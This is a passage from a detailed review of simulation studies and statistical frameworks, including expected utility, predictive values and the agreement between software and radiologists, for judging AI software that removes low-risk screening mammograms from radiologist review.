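To be clearly better on these two measures, the software would have to remove some false recalls and no cancers that radiologists had caught. That can happen if it removes very few exams. Otherwise one measure improves and the other gets worse, so Fan and colleagues consider an ambiguous result almost guaranteed. To resolve the ambiguity, they propose expected utility, which puts missed cancers and false alarms on one scale.

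Removing exams at random would also raise specificity, so a rise in specificity is not evidence that the software works. If the San Francisco clinic had removed 36% of its exams by lottery, it could have expected to avoid 36% of its false recalls, which would have raised its specificity to 94.8%. Mirai removed the same number of exams at the threshold of 0.05 but raised specificity only to 94.1%, because exams that worry radiologists also tend to get higher scores and stay on the list. However, Mirai removed far fewer of the cancers that radiologists had caught, 30 compared with about 258 for the lottery.

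Sensitivity falls less when the software and the radiologists tend to catch the same cancers. Mastrianni and colleagues prove, for several families of statistical models, that stronger agreement about diseased patients improves the combined ROC curve, while stronger agreement about healthy patients worsens it. They tested the theory on 390 images from Emory University, 119 of which showed cancer. Radiologists had caught 76.3% of the cancers, and at one threshold the software kept 85% of the cancers for radiologist review. The combination caught 69.7%, compared with the roughly 65% (0.763 × 0.85) expected if the software's and radiologists' detections had been independent.

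Software that misses the same cancers as radiologists looks safer in a simulation than equally sensitive software that misses different ones. That is fair if radiologists would go on missing those cancers, but the simulation doesn't penalize the software for missing them too.

### Simulations of removal alone

An early American simulation shows how much a result can depend on a few women. Yala, Schuster and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms*, trained a model on 212,272 mammograms and tested it on 26,540 from 7,176 other women. A regional tumour registry supplied the diagnoses. The software removed 19.3% of the test exams from radiologist review. Sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1%, and specificity rose from 93.5% to 94.2%.

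These percentages fit a test set with 191 cancers, of which radiologists caught 173 and the software removed one. The software also removed roughly 180 false recalls. Fan and colleagues took results for higher thresholds from the study's appendix. Sensitivity fell to 88.0% with 30% of exams removed, 82.7% with half removed and 75.9% with 70% removed, which means about 5, 15 and 28 lost cancers.

Yala and colleagues tested whether sensitivity fell by no more than 5 percentage points, a limit fixed in advance and called a non-inferiority margin. Testing against such a margin suits the design because removing exams alone can never show a gain in sensitivity. But with 191 cancers, a 5-point loss would mean missing cancer in nine or ten more women, which seems a lot to tolerate for removing a fifth of the exams. Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons learned from independent external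 validation of an AI tool*, used the same margin when they tested a mammography tool on British exams as a replacement for one reader, and suspected that it was still too large.

*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) reports larger simulations, using 122,969 exams from 47,877 women in central Norway. Two radiologists had read each exam. Screening had found 752 cancers, and another 205 appeared within two years. Transpara, a commercial product, scored every exam from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of exams at each score.

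In three of the study's eleven scenarios, no radiologist read the exams the software scored lowest, and two radiologists read the rest as usual. Removing the lowest-scoring 50% of exams would have missed 17 of the 752 cancers and avoided 678 false recalls. Removing 70% would have missed 33 cancers and avoided 1,299 false recalls, and removing 90% would have missed 99 cancers and avoided 2,360 false recalls. Fan and colleagues later reanalysed these scenarios and labelled them 30%, 50% and 70%, but the original definitions give 50%, 70% and 90%.

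In another scenario, one radiologist still read the lower-scoring half. This would have missed 5 cancers, compared with 17 if nobody read those exams, but it would have cut reading by 25% instead of 50%. A single reader had therefore picked up 12 of those 17 cancers.

Larsen and colleagues also give a more hopeful estimate, in which screening with half the exams removed might find 6.3 cancers per 1,000 exams, up from the 6.1 it actually found. To reach that figure, radiologists would have to catch all 45 interval cancers that had gone to a consensus meeting but were not diagnosed at screening. The gain would depend on radiologists at the meeting seeing the software's score and deciding differently, since removing exams could not produce it. This estimate therefore drops the assumption behind the other figures.

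The strongest recent simulation is also Norwegian. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran Vara's software on exams taken at ten breast centres between 2004 and 2021, using machines from four manufacturers. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at screening, and 1,812 interval cancers followed. If the software had removed 70% of exams from radiologist review, those exams would have included 107 of the cancers found at screening. Sensitivity, counting interval cancers as misses, would have fallen from 76.7% to 75.3%.

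The table puts the removal-only results side by side. The figures for Yala and colleagues are worked out from the published percentages.

| Simulation | Exams removed | Radiologist-detected cancers removed | Share of detected cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yala and colleagues, US | 19.3% | about 1 of 173 | 0.6% |
| | 70% | about 28 of 173 | 16% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, US | 36% | 30 of 716 | 4.2% |
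| | 75% | 141 of 716 | 20% |
| Larsen and colleagues, Norway | 50% | 17 of 752 | 2.3% |
| | 70% | 33 of 752 | 4.4% |
| | 90% | 99 of 752 | 13% |
| Hovda and colleagues, Norway | 50% | 21 of 5,977 | 0.4% |
| | 70% | 107 of 5,977 | 1.8% |
| | 90% | 423 of 5,977 | 7.1% |

When about 70% of exams were removed, those exams included 2% to 4% of detected cancers in the Norwegian simulations and 16% to 20% in the American ones. The software may explain some of this gap, since both Norwegian teams tested commercial products and both American teams tested research models, but the women, the recall rates and the number of readers also differed. A maker therefore could not rely on the Norwegian figures to predict how its product would perform in an American clinic.

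The large sample also lets researchers look at which cancers the software would remove. In the million-exam study, it would have removed 107, an average loss of 1.8%. Of these, 91 were invasive, and at least 16 had spread to the lymph nodes. Both radiologists, reading independently, had given 12 of the 107 a suspicion score of 3 or higher. Hovda and colleagues concede that the software should probably have scored those 12 higher.

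### Simulations that also let the software flag cancers

The proof applies only to software that does nothing but remove exams. Some developers add a second function that flags or recalls the most suspicious cases, which can raise sensitivity.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, studied software that scores exams against two thresholds. The software labels an exam normal if its score is below the lower threshold. If the score is above the upper threshold and the radiologist has cleared the exam, the software gives a warning, which the researchers call a safety net. Radiologists decide the cases in between without seeing the software's assessment. The software was an earlier version of Vara's product, and Vara funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

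The team collected 1,193,197 exams from eight German screening sites, but used most of them for other purposes, such as training. The main test used 82,851 exams, 2,793 of them with cancer, from two sites that played no part in developing the software. At the setting the team highlights, the software labelled 63% of exams normal. Sensitivity rose from 87.2% to 89.8%, and specificity from 93.4% to 94.3%.

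Those gains are relative to one radiologist, although German screening uses two. The test also included only cancers that screening had found, so the two readers together had by definition caught all of them. Every extra cancer credited to the safety net was one the other radiologist had already caught. The result is encouraging for countries that use a single reader, but it doesn't show that the software finds cancers that double reading misses.

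The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every warning. A real radiologist who has just cleared an exam might dismiss it. When the software gave fewer warnings and labelled more exams normal (73.8%), estimated sensitivity was no longer higher than that of the radiologists alone, but 0.4 points lower.

*AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) analysed 249,402 of the 272,008 screening exams performed in the Region of Southern Denmark over four years. It compared three ways of using software from the company Lunit. In one, the software cleared exams scoring below about 3 on a 100-point scale and recalled women whose exams scored above about 95, while two radiologists read the half of exams that scored in between. The researchers chose the thresholds to keep the recall rate unchanged.

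Human reading fell by 49.7%, and overall sensitivity rose by 1.33 percentage points, or about 27 more of the 2,033 cancers. The software-assisted workflow caught more of the interval cancers but fewer of the cancers that screening had found. The losses are fairly certain, since radiologists had found those cancers and biopsies had confirmed them. The gains depend on whether doctors would have found the interval cancers if the software had recalled those women, and some of the tumours might have been too small to find at that point.

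The other two scenarios replaced one reader. Replacing the first caused no detectable change in sensitivity, but replacing the second, who was usually more experienced, lowered it by 1.58 points. Many of the new disagreements between software and radiologist had no arbitration decision in the archive, so the researchers simulated those decisions with the original arbitrators' accuracy. Full removal is simpler to simulate because it requires no human decisions beyond those already made.

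A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom let software decide alone only when its own estimate of uncertainty was low. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the software decided 38% of exams this way, and cancer detection hardly changed (6.6 per 1,000 exams, against 6.7 with two radiologists). The researchers set their thresholds on half of the 41,469 exams and tested them on the other half, which was good practice but left fewer than 200 cancers for the test.

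### Weak points in the data

The most reliable numbers in a removal simulation are how many detected cancers would be lost and how many false recalls would be avoided, because recalled women had further tests. Information about women who were not recalled is much weaker, because it depends on how long researchers followed them, which varies widely.

Bernstein and colleagues followed women for 12 months, and the Norwegian and Danish teams for up to 24. Cushnan and colleagues counted cancers for 39 months and classed a woman as healthy only if she had a normal mammogram at least 20 months later. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study of exams that the software scored as high risk but radiologists did not find suspicious, required two further negative screening rounds before classing a woman as healthy.

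The choice of which cancers to count affects the AUC as well as sensitivity. In the million-exam study, Vara's software had an AUC of 0.974 when Hovda and colleagues counted only cancers found at screening. When they also counted interval cancers, the AUC for the same scores on the same exams fell to 0.921.

The Norwegian simulation may also understate the harm of removing exams that preceded an interval cancer. With 70% of all exams removed, the software would have removed 625 of these 1,812 exams. The simulation counts none of the 625 as a loss because screening had missed those cancers anyway, but some may have been visible. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, asked three radiologists to review Swiss mammograms taken before an interval cancer. The radiologists judged that 37 of 119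 (31%) showed something that deserved further investigation. A more careful reading might have caught some of those cancers, but radiologists would not have had the chance if software had removed the exams.

Archive studies also exclude some exams before the analysis starts. The Danish team excluded 8.3%, mostly because the software couldn't process the image type. Subelack and colleagues had 242 mammograms taken before an interval cancer, but their software could read only 119 because it was incompatible with some older machines. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, a British study of software that predicts future cancer, excluded 17% of 136,901 mammograms, mainly for non-standard views. The tool that Cushnan and colleagues tested was not meant for women with implants or previous breast surgery.

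These exclusions can be safe if a clinic sends such exams to a radiologist, but they reduce the workload saved, and the accuracy figures don't apply to the women left out. Exclusions for missing follow-up are harder to correct, and women who return for imaging may differ from those who don't. The San Francisco study kept only women with at least a year of imaging follow-up in the same health system. Leibig and colleagues counted a woman as healthy only if she had a later normal screen, which they admit could exclude women who dropped out or were attending their last screening at 69.

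The software and the radiologists can also be working from different images. Radiologists in San Francisco had three-dimensional mammograms for some exams, while Mirai analysed only the two-dimensional ones. Some of the cancers it scored low may have been easier to see in three dimensions. If so, the simulation understates how well software with access to all the images could perform.

Finally, a threshold can fit one archive too well. Elhakim and colleagues chose theirs on the same exams they used to measure accuracy, and they warn that this can make the software look more accurate than it is. Leibig and colleagues set a threshold at which the software, working alone, matched radiologists' sensitivity on one set of exams, then tested it on new exams. The software's sensitivity was 1.5 percentage points below the radiologists' for other women from the same six sites, a gap that could be due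 to chance, and 2.6 points below at two new sites.

Hovda and colleagues set their 70% threshold using the scores of the million exams they were studying. A clinic would have to set the threshold before seeing its patients, and the same cutoff score might then remove 60% or 80% of exams. In a fair test, researchers set the threshold first and then apply it to exams that the developers have never seen. Cushnan and colleagues could exclude every woman whose images the software's maker already had, because the British image database they used records which images it has shared with companies.

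### What the design does well

Despite these problems, no other design can provide as many cancer cases for as little money. In the million-exam study, the software would have missed 107 of 5,977 detected cancers, which puts the true miss rate for similar exams at roughly 1.5% to 2.2%. A new study that recruited its own patients would need about a million screening exams to match that precision.

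The exams also come from ordinary screening, so cancer is about as common in them as in the screened population, provided that researchers use all the exams or correct for any oversampling. The readings are decisions radiologists made about real patients, with the usual information and time pressure. Because the archive doesn't change, researchers can test every threshold on the same women and see how quickly the losses grow as the software removes more exams.

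They can also repeat the test when a company releases a new version. The four products in the British study of risk prediction typically took 8 to 79 seconds per exam, so one machine could process 100,000 exams in nine days to three months. Cushnan and colleagues consider a randomised trial the gold standard for comparing software with human readers, but note that trials are slow and expensive and that new versions keep appearing. A simulation can at least show which products and thresholds miss too many cancers to justify a trial.

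## Weighing missed cancers against false alarms

In simulations, removing scans from radiologist review almost always lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, so it is unclear whether patients would be better off. FDA scientists have proposed ways to answer that question, mainly in research papers by Fan and colleagues and Mastrianni and colleagues, which do not state FDA policy.

### Predictive values of the whole workflow

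Fan and colleagues start with PPV and NPV. They calculate both for the whole workflow, so a positive is a woman the clinic recalls and a negative is a woman it clears, whether the software or a radiologist cleared her. Write TPR for sensitivity, FPR for one minus specificity, π for prevalence and Q for (1 − π)/π. Then

PPV = ρ₊ / (ρ₊ + Q), where ρ₊ = TPR / FPR

NPV = Q / (ρ₋ + Q), where ρ₋ = (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)

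PPV rises when ρ₊ rises, and NPV rises when ρ₋ falls. Both can improve despite a small fall in sensitivity if specificity rises enough.

NPV can rise even when the software misses cancers that radiologists would have caught. When scans are removed from review, some women who would have been recalled are cleared instead. If cancer is rarer among these women than among those radiologists had already cleared, the cancer rate among all cleared women falls, so NPV rises.

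In Swedish data that Mastrianni and colleagues analysed, removing scans from radiologist review lowered sensitivity from 71.8% to 71.6% and raised specificity from 89.0% to 94.3% among women with fairly low breast density. At that group's prevalence of 3.16%, both predictive values rise, PPV from 17.6% to 29.1% and NPV from 98.98% to 99.03%. NPV was easy to improve because the radiologist had missed more than a quarter of the cancers.

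Raising NPV was much harder in San Francisco, where only one in 705 of the women whom radiologists cleared had cancer. At the threshold of 0.05, one in 82 of the women whose recalls were cancelled had cancer. PPV would have risen from 7.2% to 9.2%, but NPV would have fallen from 99.86% to 99.83%. NPV would have fallen even at 0.02, where the software removed only 10% of exams. So predictive values can also give mixed results. PPV is also an easy test to pass, since it rises whenever the software cancels a smaller share of the correct recalls than of the false ones.

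NPV depends on how many of the cleared women had cancer, and clinics rarely have complete figures for that. Incomplete follow-up can change the verdict on the software. If a clinic never learns about some of the cancers it missed, its NPV looks higher than it was, and the software then has to meet a stricter standard.

Fan and colleagues did not calculate NPV for the Norwegian simulation by Larsen and colleagues, which reported no specificity. However, the Norwegian team counted interval cancers for two years, which allows a rough check. About 0.17% of the women the programme did not recall developed an interval cancer. When the software removed half the exams, 17 of the 695 cancelled recalls (2.4%) involved cancer. Because this rate is higher than 0.17%, NPV would have fallen there as well.

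### Expected utility

Expected utility puts both kinds of error on one scale. It gives each of the four possible outcomes a value *u* and weights it by how often the outcome occurs:

EU = u_TP × π × TPR + u_FN × π × (1 − TPR) + u_FP × (1 − π) × FPR + u_TN × (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

The subscripts stand for true positive, false negative, false positive and true negative. Nobody knows the four values, but a comparison of two workflows needs only one ratio. Collecting terms gives

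EU = constant + (u_TP − u_FN) × π × TPR − (u_TN − u_FP) × (1 − π) × FPR

The constant is the utility of recalling nobody, which is the same for every workflow. Dropping it and dividing by (u_TP − u_FN) × π leaves

c = TPR − [(1 − π)/π]/U × FPR, where U = (u_TP − u_FN)/(u_TN − u_FP)

*U* is the relative utility, the number of avoided false positives judged worth one additional true positive. *c* is sensitivity minus a penalty for false positives, and a higher *c* is better. On an ROC plot, all points with the same *c* lie on a straight line, and *c* is where that line meets the vertical axis. With a prevalence of 0.7% and a *U* of 162, the penalty is 0.88 percentage points of sensitivity for every percentage point of false-positive rate.

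A second version needs only the recall rate R and the cancer detection rate D, both as shares of all women screened:

c₂ = D − R/(1 + U)

Screening programmes routinely count both. The formula doesn't require the outcomes of women whom neither workflow recalls, because those women add the same amount to both sides of the comparison.

For software that only removes exams, both versions reduce to the rule that removal raises expected utility if it avoids more than U false recalls for each detected cancer lost.

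### Where 162 and 111 come from

Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, inferred U from how radiologists behave. A radiologist can move along the ROC curve by recalling women more or less readily. If radiologists have settled at the best point, the benefit of finding a few more cancers equals the harm of the extra false alarms. The slope of the curve at that point is then Q/U, so U can be calculated from the slope and the prevalence. Data from DMIST, a large American trial of digital mammography, gave an estimate of 162, plus or minus 14%.

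This figure applies to marginal recalls, the ones radiologists are least sure about. Radiologists in San Francisco made about 13 false recalls for every cancer they found, but the ratio would be much higher among their marginal recalls.

Fan and colleagues estimated a separate U for Norway instead of using 162, because European programmes use double reading and recall fewer women. They fitted a smooth curve to Dutch recall and detection rates that Otten and colleagues had published in 2005. The curve's slope at Norway's recall rate of 3.2% gave a U of 111.

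In *Comparative Statistical Properties of Expected Utility and Area Under the ROC Curve* (2014), Abbey, Gallas and colleagues had already applied expected utility to earlier reader studies of breast imaging. It reached statistical significance in the same comparisons as the AUC, the usual measure in such studies, so the method works fairly well when a suitable U exists. They also warned against reusing a U in other countries or for other medical tasks.

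### The American reanalysis

In the simulation by Yala and colleagues, removing 30% of exams lowered sensitivity from 90.6% to 88.0% and raised specificity from 93.5% to 94.8%. In 10,000 exams with 70 cancers, this means

detected cancers lost: 70 × 0.026 = 1.8

false recalls avoided: 9,930 × 0.013 = 129

The clinic avoids 71 false recalls for each cancer it misses, well below the 162 needed to offset the loss, so utility falls. At that exchange rate, the 129 avoided recalls offset about 0.8 of a missed cancer, leaving a net loss equivalent to about one missed cancer per 10,000 exams.

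Fan and colleagues repeated the calculation for other amounts of removal. To estimate the uncertainty, they redrew the sample 5,000 times and counted how often the workflow with software did better. The table gives the main results, with lost cancers calculated from the published sensitivities.

| Exams removed | Detected cancers lost, of 173 | c | Chance that utility rose | Chance that PPV and NPV both rose |
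|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.850 | – | – |
| 10% | 1 | 0.849 | 36.5% | 36.4% |
| 19.3% | 1 | 0.851 | 72.1% | 36% |
| 20% | 2 | 0.847 | 40.9% | 13.2% |
| 30% | 5 | 0.835 | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 9 | 0.819 | 1.6% | 0% |
| 50% | 15 | 0.793 | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 28 | 0.736 | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 70 | 0.529 | 0% | 0% |

Only the 19.3% threshold, which Yala and colleagues had highlighted, gave a higher *c* than radiologists alone, and the gain was tiny. At 20%, the software missed one more cancer, and *c* fell below the value for radiologists alone. A difference that reverses because of one cancer can't show that the software is better or worse, and Fan and colleagues found no significant improvement at any threshold.

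The predictive values were even stricter measures. Radiologists had missed only 18 cancers, so the software would have had to avoid about 1,370 false recalls to offset the effect of each lost cancer on NPV. Radiologists had made only about 1,700 false recalls in total, so in practice NPV could rise only if the software lost none of the cancers they had detected.

Because *c* is zero for a clinic that recalls nobody, a percentage fall in *c* is the share of the net benefit of recall that the clinic gives up. At 30% removal, the fall is 1.8%. The paper's text gives 5%, but the values in its table don't support that. Fan and colleagues consider the loss at low removal rates small and not statistically significant. The loss is small, but the lack of significance is only weakly reassuring, because the estimate at 30% is based on five cancers and utility rose in only one resample out of eight.

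The simulation would also underestimate true utility if radiologists responded to a shorter list by choosing a better balance between cancers found and false alarms. Fan and colleagues therefore consider a simulated gain sufficient, but not necessary, to show higher utility. This reasoning depends on radiologists adjusting well, and some might recall too many women once they know that the easy exams have been removed. Fan and colleagues also do not think that higher utility is necessarily enough to show that a device is safe and effective.

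### The Norwegian reanalysis

The Norwegian data include more cancers and support a firmer conclusion. c₂ fell from 5.83 per 1,000 women screened to 5.74 with 50% of exams removed, 5.66 with 70% removed and 5.21 with 90% removed. At these three levels, the software avoided about 40, 39 and 24 false recalls for each lost cancer, far fewer than 111. Even at 50% removal, the chance that utility had risen was 0.18%.

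Removing half the exams lowered c₂ by 1.5%, and removing 90% lowered it by almost 11%. Fan and colleagues describe this as a relatively small loss for a huge reduction in reading. That seems fair for the first figure but is harder to accept for the second, where 99 of 752 detected cancers were lost.

### How far the verdict depends on U

The margin of 14% around 162 covers only part of the uncertainty. Abbey and colleagues obtained values from 66 to 227, depending on the rating scale, how long they waited to confirm diagnoses, and how they fitted the ROC curve. They argue for the conditions that give 162, but the other values change the results. Removing 30% of the American exams would raise utility at a value of 66, while even the threshold at 19.3% would lower it at 227.

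The European value looks less reliable. Otten and colleagues used old film mammograms in a laboratory. Based on their curve, the Dutch programme was expected to find 4.52 cancers per 1,000 women at a recall rate of 2%. According to *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening*, the programme found 6.3 per 1,000 in 2011 at nearly the same recall rate.

In a newer Dutch study, *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) asked 21 radiologists to score how suspicious each exam looked during routine screening, then followed the women for two years. Of the 40,829 readings, 315 were of exams from women with cancer. The researchers predict that a radiologist would find 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 exams by flagging five more exams per 1,000, and 0.27 fewer by flagging five fewer.

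These predictions imply about 35 extra false alarms for each additional cancer found and about 18 fewer for each additional cancer missed. The reasoning that produced 111 would put U for these radiologists between 18 and 35. Anywhere in that range, removing 50% or 70% of the Norwegian exams would raise utility, because the software avoided about 40 false recalls for each cancer it missed. The estimates describe single readers in another country, so they can't simply replace 111. But they show that the negative result for the Norwegian data depends heavily on an old curve.

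They also cast doubt on the method of inferring U from behaviour. It seems unlikely that a false alarm is five or more times as bad, relative to a missed cancer, in the Netherlands as in the United States. The difference more likely arises because Dutch radiologists work to a national recall target of less than 2.5%, while American radiologists have different training and may worry more about lawsuits. If so, U reflects local custom as much as a considered judgement of how much a missed cancer matters relative to a false alarm.

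It is also an average over all patients. Fan and colleagues suggest estimating U separately for groups that differ in breast density, lesion type or risk, since radiologists might accept more false alarms to find cancer in a high-risk woman.

### The value of saved reading time

The expected utility formula includes recalls and cancers but not the radiologist's time. In the American example, removing 30% of exams saves 3,000 readings per 10,000 exams, or 50 hours at a minute per reading, but results in a net loss of about one detected cancer. The clinic therefore breaks even if saving about 50 hours of reading is worth as much as detecting one cancer.

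In Norway, the trade-off is better for the first half of the exams removed. Using a U of 111, removing half would save the programme about 11,300 readings for each net cancer lost, while removing 90% would save only about 2,850.

Whether saving 50 hours of radiologists' time justifies missing one cancer depends on how the clinic uses that time. If a shortage of radiologists is keeping women from being screened, the clinic could use the time to read 3,000 more screening exams. At a prevalence of 0.7%, about 21 of those women would have cancer, and radiologists would probably find most of those cancers. In a programme that already screens every woman who comes, the saved time might only shorten the working day.

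Economic models can include time and money. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* compares reading strategies by their cost per quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life weighted for health. In the model, software reading alone reduced missed cancers from 144 to 85 but caused 4,097 false positives. It cost an extra 1.35 million Singapore dollars, or about 18,700 for each quality-adjusted year gained. That software also determines who is recalled, so the result doesn't apply to software that only removes scans from review. Researchers could apply the same method to such software if they had good estimates of how much harm a delayed diagnosis does.

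### When software and radiologists agree

Expected utility is a way to judge a workflow once its results are known. The theory that Mastrianni and colleagues published in April 2026 helps predict those results from the accuracy of the software and the radiologists and from how closely the two agree.

Suppose that software would remove 10 of 100 cancers and radiologists would miss 20. If all 10 removed cancers are among the 20 that radiologists would miss anyway, the combined workflow still finds 80. If there is no overlap, it finds only 70. If the errors are independent, it finds 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. In general,

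share positive on both = 1 − share the software calls negative − share the radiologist calls negative + share negative on both

The last term grows as agreement grows, so agreement about diseased patients protects sensitivity.

The same formula applied to healthy women gives the false alarms. For these women, agreement between the device and radiologists is harmful because the healthy exams that radiologists find suspicious stay on their list. The ideal rule-out device would therefore agree with radiologists about cancers but disagree with them about healthy women.

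Mastrianni and colleagues extend this from single thresholds to whole ROC curves. They use copulas, functions that combine two score distributions into a joint distribution with a chosen correlation. The effects reverse for software that recalls patients without asking a radiologist, so a developer whose product both removes scans and recalls patients has to balance opposing demands.

#### Emory

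In the Emory test set, the software was less accurate than the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.789 compared with 0.847. The correlation between the software's and radiologists' assessments was 0.40 for images with cancer and 0.09 for images without it. Without the software, the radiologists' sensitivity was 76.3%. The table shows sensitivity after the software removed images at three thresholds, alongside the sensitivity expected if the software and radiologists made errors independently.

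| Cancers the software kept | Sensitivity observed | Sensitivity if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 72.3% | 62.2% | 55.2% |
| 85% | 69.7% | 64.9% |
| 98% | 76.5% | 74.8% |

(Removal can't raise the value above 76.3%, so the last observed value, which is slightly higher, is presumably a rounding error.) Earlier work often assumed independence, which in this dataset would have overstated the loss of sensitivity by at least half. The assumption made little difference to specificity because the correlation for healthy images was close to zero.

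Whether the software helped at the middle threshold depended on the measure. Specificity rose from 76.8% to 88.2%, but sensitivity fell by 6.6 points and NPV was worse than without the software. Yet in a population with 70 cancers per 10,000 exams, those changes would avoid about 245 false recalls for each additional cancer missed, which is a gain in utility at a U of 162. This result probably wouldn't hold in a normal clinic, because the radiologists had flagged 23% of the healthy images in this selected sample, which left unusually many false alarms to remove.

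#### Stockholm

The Stockholm dataset includes 873 women with cancer and 7,850 healthy women screened at Karolinska University Hospital. Mastrianni and colleagues used the decisions of only one of the two radiologists, to imitate American practice. This time the software was more accurate than the radiologist, with an AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.85. The correlation was 0.67 for cancers and 0.07 for healthy women, close to the ideal pattern.

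PPV and NPV both improved at all three thresholds tested. For another setting, which removed half of the healthy women, the researchers compared results across four breast-density groups. Sensitivity fell by no more than 0.2 points in any group. Specificity rose by 7.1 points in the group with the least dense breasts and 4.3 points in the group with the densest.

This is the most favourable evidence for removal in any of the FDA scientists' papers. The choice of healthy women for the dataset may explain part of the result, since they had no cancer diagnosis during the seven-year study period and may have been easier to clear than an ordinary screening population. The radiologist had also caught only 66% of the cancers, counting those that appeared within two years. But the software was a commercial product trained on other data, so prior training on these exams can't explain the result.

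The San Francisco data show both effects of agreement. At a threshold of 0.05, we would expect 41 lost cancers and about 3,320 avoided false recalls if AI and radiologist errors were independent. The simulation found 30 and 2,444. Agreement about cancers meant 11 fewer were lost, while agreement about healthy women left nearly 900 more false recalls in place. The number of false recalls avoided per lost cancer was almost the same in both cases, but only by coincidence.

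The theory also has limits. For Emory and Stockholm, the researchers knew only one point on the radiologists' ROC curve and inferred the rest by assuming a shape similar to the software's. The measured correlations are also rough, because radiologists had recorded coarse scores or yes-or-no decisions. Still, the models fitted the observed results well, including those from a Dutch reader study. In practice, a maker needs more than accuracy figures for the software alone; it also needs exams that both the software and radiologists have assessed, preferably radiologists like those who will use the product.

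### Counting cancers lost and gained

Bernstein and colleagues avoid a relative utility altogether. Their framework, applied to the San Francisco exams, counts missed cancers in three ways, each divided by the number of removed exams:

- the gross rate counts every removed cancer;
- the net rate counts only removed cancers that radiologists had caught;
- the adjusted net rate subtracts the extra cancers that radiologists would catch on the shorter list.

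If the software removes F exams, including E cancers that radiologists had caught, and leaves H missed cancers on the list, then

adjusted net rate = (E − kH)/F

where *k* is the share of those missed cancers that radiologists would now catch. At the threshold of 0.20, the gross rate is 0.26% and the net rate 0.17%. With *k* at 30%, the adjusted rate is 0.14%.

The framework suggests setting the threshold where the adjusted rate reaches zero, so that the total number of missed cancers stays the same. The answer depends almost entirely on *k*:

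| Share of missed cancers now caught (k) | Highest threshold with no net loss | Exams removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 21% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 70% | 0.09 | 53% |

If *k* were zero, no threshold that removes a useful number of exams would qualify. Bernstein and colleagues propose regulators could require a reader study to estimate *k* and then set the threshold on local data. They expect *k* to change with the threshold, so one estimate wouldn't be enough.

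The rule is easy to explain to patients, which is an advantage over expected utility. But it doesn't count false recalls, and reducing them is the main health benefit of removal. It would reject software that missed one more cancer but spared a thousand women a false alarm. It would also accept software whose extra detections came from radiologists recalling far more healthy women. And although the total number of missed cancers stays the same, some women whose cancers a radiologist would have found go undiagnosed so that others can benefit.

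Bernstein and colleagues also compare this with a threshold chosen by Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For Mirai alone, the index is highest at a threshold of 0.20. Abbey and colleagues found that expected utility gives nearly the same answers as Youden's index at the prevalence in DMIST, but this doesn't justify using 0.20, because the index should be applied to the combined workflow, not to the software alone. At 0.20, the workflow avoids only 41 false recalls for each lost cancer. Of the thresholds reported, only 0.02 avoids more than 162 per lost cancer. It avoids 593 false recalls and loses two cancers, which are too few for a reliable ratio.

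### Who should set the exchange rate

Bernstein and colleagues object that relative utility is hard to define and hard to justify economically or ethically. They are right, but any threshold a clinic chooses still trades missed cancers against false recalls. Raising Mirai's threshold from 0.04 to 0.05 avoids another 512 false recalls but leaves another 12 cancers undetected, or about 43 false recalls avoided per cancer missed. Raising it from 0.19 to 0.20 avoids only 24 per cancer missed. If radiologists read as before, a clinic that chooses 0.20 has accepted that 24-to-1 trade, whatever formula it used.

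Makers benefit from a low U because it makes removal look better. Radiologists know the consequences of both errors, but their habits vary too much between countries to serve as a neutral standard. Women bear both kinds of harm, and the harm from false alarms is significant. According to *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography*, more than half of women screened ten times in the United States get at least one false alarm, and more than 20% have an unnecessary biopsy.

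However, a single ratio may not capture what women want. *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* reports on online discussions with 50 women. They were positive about the technology's potential but insisted that humans stay central to screening. They also wanted clear responsibility for decisions and software that worked equally well for everyone. A device could have a high expected utility without meeting any of these requirements.

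Van der Waal and colleagues call the target range for recall rates a matter of policy, to be informed by evidence about the trade-off. U should be set the same way. A national programme could choose a value after consulting women and radiologists. The United States has no single national programme, so the FDA would probably have to choose one when it weighs benefits and risks. Whoever sets the value should publish it before a study begins and ask for results across a plausible range of values. If the conclusion changes within that range, the evidence isn't strong enough to settle the matter.

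### Non-inferiority margins

A non-inferiority margin also assigns a weight to missed cancers, though less explicitly. The software passes if the confidence interval for its loss of sensitivity stays within the margin.

In 10,000 exams with 70 cancers, the 5-point margin Yala and colleagues used would allow the software to lose 3.5 cancers. Across all American mammograms, that would be about 14,000 lost cancers a year. At a U of 162, a clinic would have to avoid 567 false recalls per 10,000 exams to make up for losing 3.5 cancers, which is almost nine in ten of the false recalls the radiologists in that study made. A 5-point margin is therefore hard to reconcile with the trade-off American radiologists appear to accept.

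The margin can instead be based on the expected benefit. In the same study, removing 30% of exams avoided 129 false recalls per 10,000, enough to offset about 0.8 of a missed cancer, or a loss of 1.1 points of sensitivity. On that basis, a margin of about one point would be reasonable, perhaps slightly more if the saved time clearly helps patients.

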